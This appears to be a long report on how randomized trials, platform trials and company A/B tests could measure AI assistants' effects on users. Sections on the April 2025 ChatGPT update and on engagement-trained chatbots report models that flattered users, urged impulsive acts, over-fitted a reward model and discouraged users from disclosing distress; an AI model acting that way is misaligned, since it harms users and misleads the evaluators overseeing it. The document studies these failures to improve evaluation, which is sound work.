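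O'Brien and Fleming's alternative, which *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* compares with Pocock's, sets very strict thresholds for early analyses and looser ones for later analyses. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol for a trial of kidney treatment in intensive care, uses it for three analyses, at significance levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. Allowing early stopping raised the planned sample only from 546 people to 560. A similar percentage increase would take an AI trial from 1,560 people per arm to about 1,600.

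Early stopping saves more time when outcomes arrive sooner. Tumours can take weeks to respond, so Pocock suggested waiting three months before counting each patient, and new patients keep joining during that wait. The problem is worse in an AI trial with three weeks of enrolment and four weeks of follow-up, because everyone joins before anyone has a final result. Early checks can reduce enrolment much more when each person does one task in one sitting.

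### RECOVERY and the speed of a platform trial

An adaptive trial is one that researchers may change in response to its own data while it runs, usually by rules set in advance. A platform trial has a master protocol under which researchers can add and remove treatments. *Platform trials*, a review for doctors who treat surgical patients, notes that people often confuse the two terms, and that many trials are both. *Refractory Status Epilepticus and Therapeutic Uncertainties* notes that adding an arm to an existing platform takes less regulatory and ethical approval work than starting a separate trial.

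A shared control arm also reduces the number of participants needed. Testing three models in separate trials, with 1,560 people in each arm, takes 9,360 people, while one platform trial with a single control arm takes 6,240. Making the control arm larger than the others reduces the total a little further, because every comparison uses it. The standard rule for k treatments that start together is to make the control arm √k times as large as each treatment arm. With three models, that reduces the total to about 5,800 for the same precision.

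RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19, is the best-known example of how fast a platform trial can work. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial from that independent committee's viewpoint. The investigators began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020, applied for approval on 13 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. Patients received usual care, either alone or with one of four drugs, and the main outcome was death within 28 days. Twice as many patients were assigned to usual care alone as to each drug, the ratio the √k rule gives for four treatments.

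By 8 June, 176 hospitals had enrolled 11,303 patients, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. Of these patients, 6,425 were in the comparison of dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, with usual care. The investigators closed the dexamethasone arm that day and announced the result on 16 June, 99 days after they began the protocol. Dexamethasone cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among those who needed oxygen, but did not reduce deaths among patients who needed neither.

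RECOVERY announced its first result eight days after the last enrolment, whereas Active Site's paper appeared 180 days after its last laboratory session. This comparison somewhat overstates RECOVERY's speed, because the announcement was preliminary. Patients who joined after 19 May had not yet reached day 28, although recruitment had peaked in April. RECOVERY could still report quickly because the outcome was simple, hospital staff recorded it on a short follow-up form, and the trial's statisticians had been running much the same analysis for the monitoring committee every two weeks.

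An AI trial could copy all of this. Software can record whether a participant finished a task, and analysts can write and test their code before the first person joins. RECOVERY's recruitment, which exceeded 400 patients a day at the April peak, would be much harder to copy. Those patients were arriving at hospitals anyway, while an AI trial has to find and usually pay its participants.

RECOVERY tested 14 treatments in adults over its first two years, or one every 52 days. That is close to the median of 50 days between OpenAI's frontier releases. Testing the treatments took more than 45,000 patients.

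### Who sees the early results

Only RECOVERY's monitoring committee saw interim results, and it had decided not to recommend stopping early for benefit unless deaths had fallen by at least 3 to 3.5 standard errors. That threshold was strict enough that even twenty checks would barely raise the risk of a false alarm. On 28 May, the data showed 14% fewer deaths with dexamethasone, a reduction of about 2.6 standard errors, with a p-value just under 1%. The data also showed signs of harm among patients who did not need oxygen, and the committee waited for more complete data.

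It came under strong pressure over another drug, hydroxychloroquine. On 22 May, a medical journal published a large non-randomized study that linked the drug to 34% higher mortality. The UK medicines regulator then told the investigators to stop giving it to new patients and asked for the unblinded death figures. The committee reviewed the data, kept the figures confidential and persuaded the regulator to let recruitment continue. By 4 June, the trial had effectively ruled out even a modest benefit. The journal retracted the non-randomized study the next day.

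A trial of AI models would need similar protection, and perhaps more. A developer that saw results after two weeks would have a commercial reason to announce them if its model was ahead, and a reason to withdraw the model if it was behind. Pocock warned that showing interim results to investigators can change how they behave for the rest of the trial. Participants might also behave differently if they heard that one assistant was ahead.

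RECOVERY's first four treatments also competed for patients, so the committee had to weigh getting a more convincing negative result for one drug against recruiting faster for another. The investigators later avoided this with a factorial design, which randomizes patients separately for different treatments. A patient could receive aspirin, colchicine, both or neither, and count towards both comparisons. More than 10,000 patients joined each of those comparisons in the winter of 2020–21. An AI trial could separately randomize the model and a feature such as long-term memory. But a participant can't use two models as their only assistant, so rival models would still compete for participants.

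### Comparing people who joined at the same time

On a platform that runs for years, some people in the control arm will have joined before a new model was added. Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues (2023) call these people non-concurrent controls in *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials*. Concurrent controls are those who joined while the new arm was open.

In an invented example, 50% of the control arm succeeds at a task with an older assistant from January to March. From April to June, 56% of new control participants succeed because people in general have had more practice with AI. A new model joins the trial in April, and 60% of its users succeed. Compared with concurrent controls, the new model adds 4 points. If researchers pool equal numbers of controls from both periods, the control rate is 53% and the new model appears to add 7 points, 3 of which come from the earlier controls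 having had less practice with AI.

Researchers can reuse older control data without recruiting more people, and the later an arm joins, the more statistical power it could gain from that data, as *Developing generic templates to shape the future* points out. They can try to subtract the time trend with a statistical model, but Bofill Roig and colleagues explain that this removes the bias only if the trend is the same in every arm and adds to the outcome in the same way. That assumption is doubtful for AI assistants, because practice might help people much more with a model that needs careful instructions than with one that doesn't. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* lists changes in standard care, the mix of patients and the season as causes of such trends. Each has a counterpart in AI trials, such as new free tools, a different mix of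 users, or the weeks before school exams.

Concurrent controls can mislead as well if the balance between arms changes. Suppose a new model makes no difference. In the first month, when everyone has a 50% success rate, the trial assigns 1,000 people to the control and 500 to the new model. In the second month, when everyone has a 60% success rate, it assigns 1,000 to each. Over both months, 55% of the control arm succeeds and 56.7% of the new model's users do, because more of them joined in the easier month. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the arms within each month and then averaging:

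effect = w₁ × (new₁ − control₁) + w₂ × (new₂ − control₂)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and the month with the more precise comparison gets more weight. In this example both differences are zero, so the estimated effect is zero too.

### When the control is replaced

In a drug trial, a treatment that beats the control may become the new standard of care, which the remaining treatments then have to beat. This has happened in RECOVERY and in STAMPEDE, a British prostate cancer trial. *Design of platform trials with a change in the control treatment arm* (Greenstreet, Jaki and colleagues, 2023) examines whether researchers should keep the data from before the change.

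One worked example is based on an HIV trial with four arms and two stages, with 43 patients per arm in each stage. In this example, one treatment becomes the control after the first stage while a better one is still in the trial. When the first-stage data were kept, the chance of showing that the better treatment was superior fell by as much as 52.6 percentage points. The new control was chosen because it did well in the first stage, and some of that was probably luck. Keeping those results can make the control look better than it is, so the better treatment's advantage is harder to detect.

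The effect on the trial as a whole was much smaller. Keeping the old data reduced the chance of finding the best treatment at some point in the trial by at most 1.7 points, because the best treatment usually became the control first. Greenstreet and colleagues also warn that stopping thresholds calculated for the original control no longer guarantee the planned error rate after the control changes. They suggest that a new trial may sometimes be better.

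For AI models, the natural control is often the model that people already use, which changes every six or seven weeks at each of the two developers. The bias that Greenstreet and colleagues describe should be weaker here, because new models become the default on the developer's schedule, whether or not they did well in the trial. A lack of concurrent data is the bigger problem. If it takes three months to recruit enough people for a comparison and the control changes twice in that time, no comparison with a single control gets enough people.

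A fixed snapshot of an older model would be a more practical control. Researchers could compare every new model with it for as long as the provider keeps it available, typically about a year. Before the provider retires it, they could run it alongside its replacement for a few months to measure the difference between them. They could also directly compare any two models that were in the trial at the same time.

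### Always-On Experimentation

Most platform trials set the schedule or rules for checking results in advance. *Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 1 October 2026) proposes a design that lets researchers check results continuously and add or remove treatments whenever they like, as long as each decision depends only on data they already have. The paper names testing the emerging capabilities of language models as one possible use.

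The trial is a series of sub-experiments, all of which include the control. A new one begins whenever the team adds or removes a treatment. The team then sets the share of new participants that will go to each arm, optionally using earlier results, and keeps those shares fixed until the next sub-experiment begins. Each sub-experiment has its own random assignment, so researchers always compare people who joined during the same sub-experiment.

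For each treatment, the team keeps a running score that works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the treatment is better than the control. After each participant in either of the two arms, the team multiplies the wealth by

1 − λ + λ × g(ψ̂) / g(δ)

Here λ is the share of the wealth at stake, between 0 and 1, and ψ̂ is a very rough estimate of the effect from that one participant. The threshold δ is the effect the treatment has to exceed, and g is a rescaling that keeps the wealth from becoming negative.

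The formula becomes much simpler when people either succeed or fail, half of them get the new model, and the question is whether it is better at all (δ = 0). A success with the new model multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ. A success in the control arm multiplies it by 1 − λ, and a failure in either arm leaves it unchanged. If both arms have the same success rate p, the average multiplier is

½ × p × (1 + λ) + ½ × p × (1 − λ) + (1 − p) = 1

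The bet is fair when the two models are equally good, so the gambler should not expect a profit. If the new model is better, successes are more common in its arm and the gambler's wealth tends to grow.

The mathematician Jean Ville proved that in a fair or unfavourable game, a gambler who starts with wealth of 1 has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the team therefore declares the new model better when the wealth reaches 20. The limit holds however often the team checks the results, which makes this an anytime-valid test. By setting δ to a small negative number, the team can instead test whether the new model is at most slightly worse than the old one.

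This freedom requires more participants when effects are small. If success rates are 50% and 55%, the best possible stake is just under 5% of the wealth, and reaching a wealth of 20 takes, on average, about 5,000 people across both arms. An ordinary trial with 80% power and one analysis at the end needs 3,120. Sandoval and colleagues report that, in simulations, their method matched the power of platform trials with fewer participants. But those simulations used effects of 25 to 55 percentage points, far larger than the likely difference between one model and the next.

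### Controlling false discoveries as models keep arriving

A trial that never ends will eventually produce false findings, even if each test is sound. If twenty new models are no better than the control and each has a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one is about 64%. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (Robertson and Wason, 2018) discusses this problem for "perpetual" platform trials. The STAMPEDE trial, for example, began in 2005 with five comparisons, and researchers have since added more. A rule that keeps the chance of any false finding below 5% would have to become stricter with every test, until later treatments had almost no chance of passing.

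Sandoval and colleagues instead control the false discovery rate, the average share of declared findings that are false. Each new treatment gets a share of the 5% error budget, and its share is larger if the trial has already made discoveries:

α for this treatment = 5% × its share × (discoveries so far + 1)

The shares can add up to no more than 1. If they are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, the first model needs a wealth of 40. The second needs 80 if the trial has made no discovery yet, but only 40 if the first model has already passed. The tenth would need 20,480 if the first nine had all failed. Wealth grows by multiplication, so reaching 20,480 takes only about 2.7 times as many people as reaching 40. Still, the newest models, which people care about most, would take the longest to test. The team could choose shares that shrink more gradually.

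The rule makes sense for a company looking for improvements. It is less suitable if a "discovery" means that a model helps novices with something dangerous. The trial would then need more evidence to raise an alarm about the tenth model because the first nine were harmless. In a safety trial, missing a real danger may be much worse than a false alarm, so each model should probably have its own fixed threshold.

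Sandoval and colleagues tested their method on records of headline experiments that the website Upworthy ran from 2013 to 2015, with an average of 634 treatments a month. They simulated a continuous trial with up to ten headlines at a time. The false discovery rate stayed below 5%. Over 18 months, the method found about 1,900 true effects, within 30% of the number that a procedure that already knew the true effects would find. Versions without the correction had a false discovery rate about ten times as high.

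### Does the population stay the same?

The mathematics of Always-On Experimentation assumes that all participants come from one unchanging population. The Upworthy test is a weak check of this assumption, because the researchers held the control's click rate constant within each simulated month.

In METR's repeat trial with software developers, developers increasingly refused to work without AI, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from AI. A platform trial running through that period would have had different kinds of participants at the end than at the start, which is one way such trials can fail.

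Fresh randomization provides more protection than the formal assumption suggests. In the simple version of the bet, the average multiplier is 1 whatever the success rate p is that month. So the false-alarm limit still holds if people get better at the task or the task gets harder, as long as the new model makes no difference in any period.

Stopping early can mislead a team when a model's effect varies between users. Suppose a model raises success by 5 points among practised users and lowers it by 5 points among beginners. If mostly practised users join in the first two months, the wealth may reach its threshold, and the team will declare the model better and remove it from the trial. That finding is true of the people who took part, but if most later users are beginners, the model will make the typical user worse off, and the trial will no longer collect the data that could show this. A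 team could reduce this risk by recruiting fixed shares of beginners and practised users and by continuing to test some models after they pass.

The main version of the method also requires each person to take part only once. This rules out a standing panel whose members try each new model in turn, which would be the cheapest way to recruit. Sandoval and colleagues offer another version that allows repeated participation, but it assumes that earlier treatments affect people for only a known, limited number of sub-experiments. That assumption may not hold for AI assistants, because someone who has learned to write good instructions for one may keep that skill for years.

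### Treating the whole changing system as one arm

Researchers can put an entire AI service in one trial arm and let it change, instead of giving each model its own arm. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu call this dynamic deployment in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (2025). They argue that hospitals usually freeze an AI model before using it, and that this works poorly for language models because their behaviour also depends on users, instructions and other software. By 2024, researchers had counted only 86 randomized trials of machine-learning tools in medicine worldwide.

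In a dynamic deployment, the treatment is the whole system, including the model, the interface, the staff who use it and the procedure for updating it. The hospital monitors outcomes such as readmissions within 30 days and the time doctors spend on each note. It can respond by retraining the model, changing its instructions, training the staff or switching to a new version from another company. A randomized trial can compare such a system with ordinary care.

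Testing whole systems is worthwhile because it can reveal failures that a test of the model alone would miss. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes such a failure. A program for detecting diabetic eye disease matched specialists in a large study of existing records but failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out.

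The main objection is safety. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* points out that an update in the middle of a trial may put patients at risk before anyone has validated it. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in surgical robotics or in systems that act without human supervision. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests a safer sequence for new versions. The new model first runs in the background, and reviewers check its output without anyone acting on it. The organization then begins a limited rollout, with stopping criteria set in advance.

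Rosenthal and colleagues also allow dynamic deployments without a control group. These can help a hospital improve its system, but they have the weakness of any before-and-after comparison. With a control group, a hospital can measure whether its AI service helps patients over a year. The result averages over every version in use during the trial, so a developer can't use it to determine whether last month's model is safer than the one before.

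### How quickly a standing trial could report

A hypothetical platform trial of general-purpose assistants compares three new models with a control. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 55% takes 1,560 people per arm, or 6,240 in all, by the usual sample-size formula. Participants use their assistant for four weeks. The table is based on an assumed analysis time of eight days, as in RECOVERY.

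| | 2,000 recruits a month | 10,000 recruits a month |
|---|---|---|
| Time to enrol 6,240 people | 95 days | 19 days |
| With four weeks of follow-up | 123 days | 47 days |
| With eight days of analysis | 131 days | 55 days |
| Room for a new model | Every 32 days | Every 6 days |

At the slower rate, the trial would take more than four months to produce a result for a model added on its release day. By then, the developer would typically have released two newer models, but the tested one would probably still be in the chat app, where models have stayed for a median of 170 days. At the faster rate, the result would arrive at about the time of the next release.

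The last row shows how often an arm becomes free if the three models join at different times. With 2,000 recruits a month, the platform could keep up with either OpenAI or Anthropic, but not both, since together they release a frontier model about every 24 days. To test a particular model sooner, researchers could assign half the recruits to it and the other half to the control. That would cut its enrolment period to 47 days but stop recruitment for the other two models until then.

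Payments and fees would come to about $0.9 million a year at the slower rate and $4.4 million at the faster one, assuming about $37 per person for five minutes of use a day. Recruiting enough people may be harder than finding the money. The Oxford trial of medical advice enrolled 1,298 people in 55 days, or about 700 a month, though the researchers may not have needed to go faster. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to Amazon's study of attack planning. More than 2,000 registered, and the study ended up with 527 usable participants. At that rate, a platform would have to invite about 27,000 people to get 2,000 usable participants. Amazon had unusually strict entry requirements, including limits on what participants could already know about the subject, so a trial open to most adults should lose fewer people.

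These figures also depend on the size of the effect. Detecting a gain of 2.5 points, which is plausible between two successive models, requires four times as many people. Even with 10,000 recruits a month, enrolment would then take two and a half months.

### Twice a year or all the time

METR's essay proposes twice-yearly trials, which companies could fund jointly or government AI safety institutes could run. The trials could become more frequent over time. A footnote suggests a "continuous" trial for any period when decision-makers need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting new participants and observe their performance as new models came out.

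The essay covers the continuous version in only one sentence and does not describe its control group. The trial would need to keep recruiting controls too, or it would be hard to separate improvements in the models from changes in the participants. At Active Site's pace of 153 people in eight weeks, a laboratory trial of this kind would take about ten months to include the roughly 800 people needed to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

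Continuous trials are much more realistic for tasks at a computer than for laboratory work, where each round needs trained supervisors and a fully equipped room. Twice-yearly trials are probably better for laboratory work, but a team on a fixed schedule can't respond to a sudden jump in capability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes small, fast grants for urgent studies when that happens, along with longer studies that follow users from one generation of models to the next.

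No one appears to have published a platform trial of general-purpose AI models. Four frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, but Hong and colleagues describe a fixed, single-site design with two arms and no separate arm for each new model. METR's two developer trials come closest to a repeated study. They used a similar method and some of the same people, but had no common protocol or shared control group. The difficulties METR met in its second trial would also affect a permanent platform whose control group has to work without AI.

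### Delays that remain

A platform trial can have its protocol, software and analysis ready before a model exists, although an ethics board may still have to approve changes such as a new arm. The platform can't shorten the time an effect takes to appear, so a trial that measures dependence over four weeks takes four weeks even if 10,000 people join on the first day.

This matters most before release. Even a platform with participants on call could not fit a four-week study into a three-week pre-release window unless the developer delayed the release. Participants could complete part of the follow-up before training ended if the developer gave them an earlier version of the model, but the result would then apply to the released model only if later training had not changed the behaviour being studied.

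A long-running platform trial also needs new tasks regularly, because later models may have seen published ones in training. Experts have to check that the new tasks are as hard as the old ones. If the new tasks are easier, success rates will rise in every arm, and comparisons between models that were never in the trial together will be wrong.

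## Randomized tests that companies run on their own users

A company that runs a chatbot doesn't need to recruit participants, because millions of people already use its product. It can give a new model to some of them at random and compare the groups a week later. These tests are fast enough for almost any release schedule, but they mostly measure what software can count within days, such as ratings and return visits.

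### How an A/B test works

An A/B test is a randomized trial inside a working product. Software randomly assigns each account to one version of the product, which the user then gets at every visit. The service already logs messages, ratings and visits, so the company needs no questionnaires or laboratory staff.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tested the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta typically gave a new model to 10% of traffic, kept the current model for another 10%, and compared the two over seven days. It tested eight versions between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025, about one a month, and seven of them increased engagement.

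The version that failed had looked unusually good in automated scoring beforehand. Meta had trained a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, and on prompts from real users it scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time. In a week of live testing with real users, one of Meta's two engagement measures barely moved and the other fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had fitted the new version too closely to the reward model.

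The measure that fell, which Meta calls depth, needs some care:

depth = total engagement in the arm / number of users who engaged at all

Suppose 50 people in the control arm send 20 messages each. In the arm with the new model, 50 similar people also send 20 each, and the model leads ten more people in that arm to send five each. Depth, the average number of messages per person who sends any, is 20 in the control arm but 17.5 in the new model's arm, although the new model doesn't make anyone send fewer messages. Dividing by everyone assigned to each arm would avoid this, because the new model can't change how many people were assigned.

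Automatic assignment can also go wrong. *The Washington Post* tested AI answers in its site search in autumn 2024 and assigned readers by browser cookie, so a reader who switched devices could have been in both groups. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), an analysis of 37,561 of those readers, reports that the share who got AI answers varied from day to day. The two groups also differed slightly before their first search, by more than chance would easily explain. Adjusting for those differences barely changed the estimates, but checking this requires the underlying records.

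### Staged rollouts and holdbacks

Companies often release a new version in stages, either to limit the damage from a fault or because they lack the computing power to serve everyone at once. Comparing people who have the new version with people still waiting for it shows the new version's causal effect only if the order of access is random or unrelated to the outcome. A release that starts with paying subscribers, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did, does not meet this condition.

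Release by country is often easier to analyse. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares how petitions changed in each place, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in the countries with early access − change in Australia

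If the share of successful petitions had risen from 10% to 13% in the early countries and from 8% to 10% in Australia (invented figures), the estimated effect would be 3 − 2 = 1 percentage point. This assumes that success would have changed equally everywhere without the tool. The study found that the tool changed how petitions read but not how well they did. Low use doesn't explain that result, since the researchers estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions started with access to the tool. But Australia was the only comparison country, so a local event during those eleven weeks could have distorted the estimate.

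A university researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed for their RAND study called phased rollouts an underused opportunity. Companies often can't give everyone a new product at once, so coordinating the order with academics would add little burden. Paskov and colleagues suggest that such rollouts can support causal claims when infrastructure limits, geography or user tiers determine who gets access first. User tiers are the weakest basis for these claims, because people choose whether to pay. A company could instead randomize the order within each tier and country, which would make the rollout a randomized trial until everyone had access.

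A staged release may not last long. OpenAI rolled out a ChatGPT update in about a day in April 2025. It released ChatGPT for Teens over three weeks in 2026, from 18 August to 8 September, when Australia was due to get full access. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI also began taking applications on 8 September for $5 million of research grants on teenagers and AI. OpenAI promised decisions by 13 November, more than nine weeks later. By then, grant holders could study the staged release only in retrospect, from OpenAI's records.

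A holdback keeps a randomly chosen group on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. Meta's analytics team used a similar long comparison when it sent some Facebook users only a few notifications. In a post reproduced in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), the team says it kept the experiment running for a year because it suspected that greater satisfaction would eventually increase use. Usage, the company's own measure, fell at first but slowly recovered, and after a year the people who got fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the others. A short test would have wrongly suggested that sending fewer notifications reduces long-term use.

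Two tests at the Chinese technology company Alibaba had no such holdback. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week trial with 5,940 customer service agents, some of whom got an AI assistant that suggested replies. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a 17-day trial in which some of 647 workers supervised an AI system that handled chats itself. In both cases, Alibaba gave the tool to everyone the day after the trial ended, so no control group remained to show whether a year of AI help would improve or weaken workers' own skills.

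Frequent releases make holdbacks harder to interpret. At OpenAI's median gap of 50 days between releases, a group that stayed on one model for six months would miss three or four successors, and comparing it with other users would measure the combined effect of those releases. The comparison couldn't show which release caused a problem, but it could reveal a gradual decline. The company would also have to keep the old model running, which takes computing power and staff time.

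### Rare harms in a service with 500 million users

In spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI could have run a trial able to detect a rise in a harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 with about 471,000 people across both arms, less than 0.1% of those users. If the new version doubled the harm, the trial would cause about 24 extra cases and a full release about 50,000. With 10% of users in each arm, as at Meta, a company with 500 million weekly users could detect the doubling of a harm that affects only 1 person in 2 million.

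An A/B test can detect a harm only if the company records it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. They report that in early 2025 the company's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so even a very large A/B test could not have detected a rise in either.

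After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI began to estimate how many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. From a sample of conversations, it put the figure at 0.07%. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 1.2 million people per arm to detect a rise to 0.08%. That is far beyond any outside trial, but the two arms together would have been only 0.3% of the 800 million people using ChatGPT each week by then. Across all those users, such a rise would mean another 80,000 people showing these possible signs.

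### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On 28 April it began moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update had passed the company's checks.

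OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model without users, generally looked good, including those of behaviour. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily.

The exception was a hands-on check by experienced staff, some of whom felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team that handled ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and three employees said that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI went ahead because the user data looked good.

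None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and usage. OpenAI had also started using thumbs ratings as a reward in training, and believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Training and testing therefore relied partly on the same kind of feedback. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its advice has improved. The A/B result is therefore much weaker evidence than a test whose outcome was independent of that feedback would have been.

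The previous version was also a poor baseline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that these included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored. Comparing the March and April versions couldn't reveal a fault they shared, but a holdback group kept on a 2024 version might have.

Afterwards, OpenAI decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give hands-on checks more weight. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and promised to explain even subtle updates publicly. OpenAI said it would improve its A/B tests and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not say which outcomes it would add or how long the tests would run.

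OpenAI would probably have caught this fault within days, without a longer trial, if it had scored a sample of conversations in each arm for sycophancy. Flattery is visible in a single conversation, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

### When ratings and return visits mislead

Users' preference for flattery is a general problem for A/B tests. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and rated their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13% higher. The experiments also showed that sycophancy could harm people's judgement. A company that chose a model by quality ratings and stated likelihood of return would have picked the sycophantic one despite that harm.

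*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict in an attempt to train Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, to keep users. The researchers simulated conversations and selected replies by predicting how users would behave. Selecting only for users' agreement produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that came from selecting for a mix of 26 signals.

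Selecting for agreement and similar signals also reduced signs of distress in the simulated users. These users were writing shorter messages, however, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that they were disclosing less rather than feeling better. If a company counts signs of psychosis or self-harm in its logs, a version that discourages people from talking about their problems could therefore appear to reduce those problems.

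Return visits are still somewhat useful as a measure. People can't benefit from a mental health chatbot they have stopped using. Zhu and colleagues also cite research in which people who used Ash more improved more on a depression questionnaire, although this association doesn't show that Ash caused the improvement. Slingshot's live A/B test found that the version trained on the mix of signals increased longer-term return visits. The test didn't measure depression, because questionnaires burden users and many people stop answering them, whereas software logs return visits automatically.

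The link between use and wellbeing may be weaker for general assistants. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that wellbeing tended to be more closely related to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. The study was not a trial, but it gives reason to doubt that time spent with an assistant is a good substitute for asking people about their wellbeing.

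Some effects also develop too slowly for a one-week test. The longest study by Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging AI, a neutral AI or no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks, so a seven-day test would have ended after four.

A company's chat logs may not show where a social effect comes from. Zhao and colleagues, who paid people to give up AI assistants, cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. If people ask an assistant for everyday help with work instead of asking a colleague, a company that looks for social effects only in emotional conversations will miss that change.

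Companies could measure slow outcomes by surveying a random sample from each arm after a month or more. Detecting a difference in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations takes about 1,570 responses per arm. If 5% of people responded, the company would have to invite about 31,400 people per arm, a tiny share of a large service's users. The main risk is that different kinds of people respond in each arm, especially if one version drives unhappy users away. The company should therefore include people who have stopped using the product in its invitations. It would also have to keep the two arms separate until the survey was over.

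### Outside researchers and company experiments

Some developers already work with universities on randomized trials. An ethics board approved the month-long ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and MIT, and the researchers registered their plan in advance, as OpenAI notes. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a trial by researchers from OpenAI and Bocconi University in Italy, in which more than 1,000 students worked on a marketing case. The researchers randomly assigned class periods to ChatGPT, training in causal reasoning, both or neither. Students with ChatGPT scored almost one point higher on a five-point scale, while the training led to a wider range of ideas. The trial used GPT-4o, which GPT-5 had replaced as ChatGPT's default a year before the report came out.

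OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports early results from a trial of study mode, a ChatGPT feature that guides students through problems. The trial compared two versions of study mode with ordinary online resources without AI among more than 300 college students. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam, but their neuroscience results were not distinguishable from the control group's. OpenAI acknowledges that short studies of exam scores can miss effects on persistence or motivation. With the University of Tartu and Stanford, it is testing longer-term measures among nearly 20,000 Estonian students over several months.

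Except perhaps for the Estonian project, these are separate studies with recruited participants or whole classes. They don't show outsiders the A/B tests that companies use to choose between models. Results from live products are published late, if at all. Nie and colleagues published Meta's results almost a year after the last test, and the two papers on Alibaba came out about two years after the trials. So a test that a company finishes in a week can still fail the market-life standard for outsiders.

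Access to usage data alone doesn't solve this. Anthropic lets outside groups, including METR, study Claude conversations through its own analysis tool. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save programmers more time than older ones. But the programmers weren't randomly assigned to models, and early adopters may also give new models different tasks. Anthropic says it checked its partners' proposals for legal risk but did not steer them based on whether the findings would make it look good.

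For A/B tests to provide independent evidence, companies would have to register each test's outcomes, length and planned analysis before it starts. Otherwise a company can search its logs for a favourable result. Slingshot's system tracks 39 kinds of user behaviour, and testing each at the 5% level would produce about two false findings on average. Zhu and colleagues correct for this, but outsiders who see only the measures a company chose to publish can't tell whether it has done the same. A public register should also include tests that a company abandons.

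Researchers would need the assignment records, the rules for excluding accounts and the outcomes in each arm, as the *Washington Post* test illustrates. They would also need permission to survey users, because logs don't record loneliness or lost skills. Conversations are highly private, so researchers might have to work on the company's systems and take away only totals. Without the company's help, researchers have little to study. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) points out that only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, so outsiders have to ask people to donate their data.

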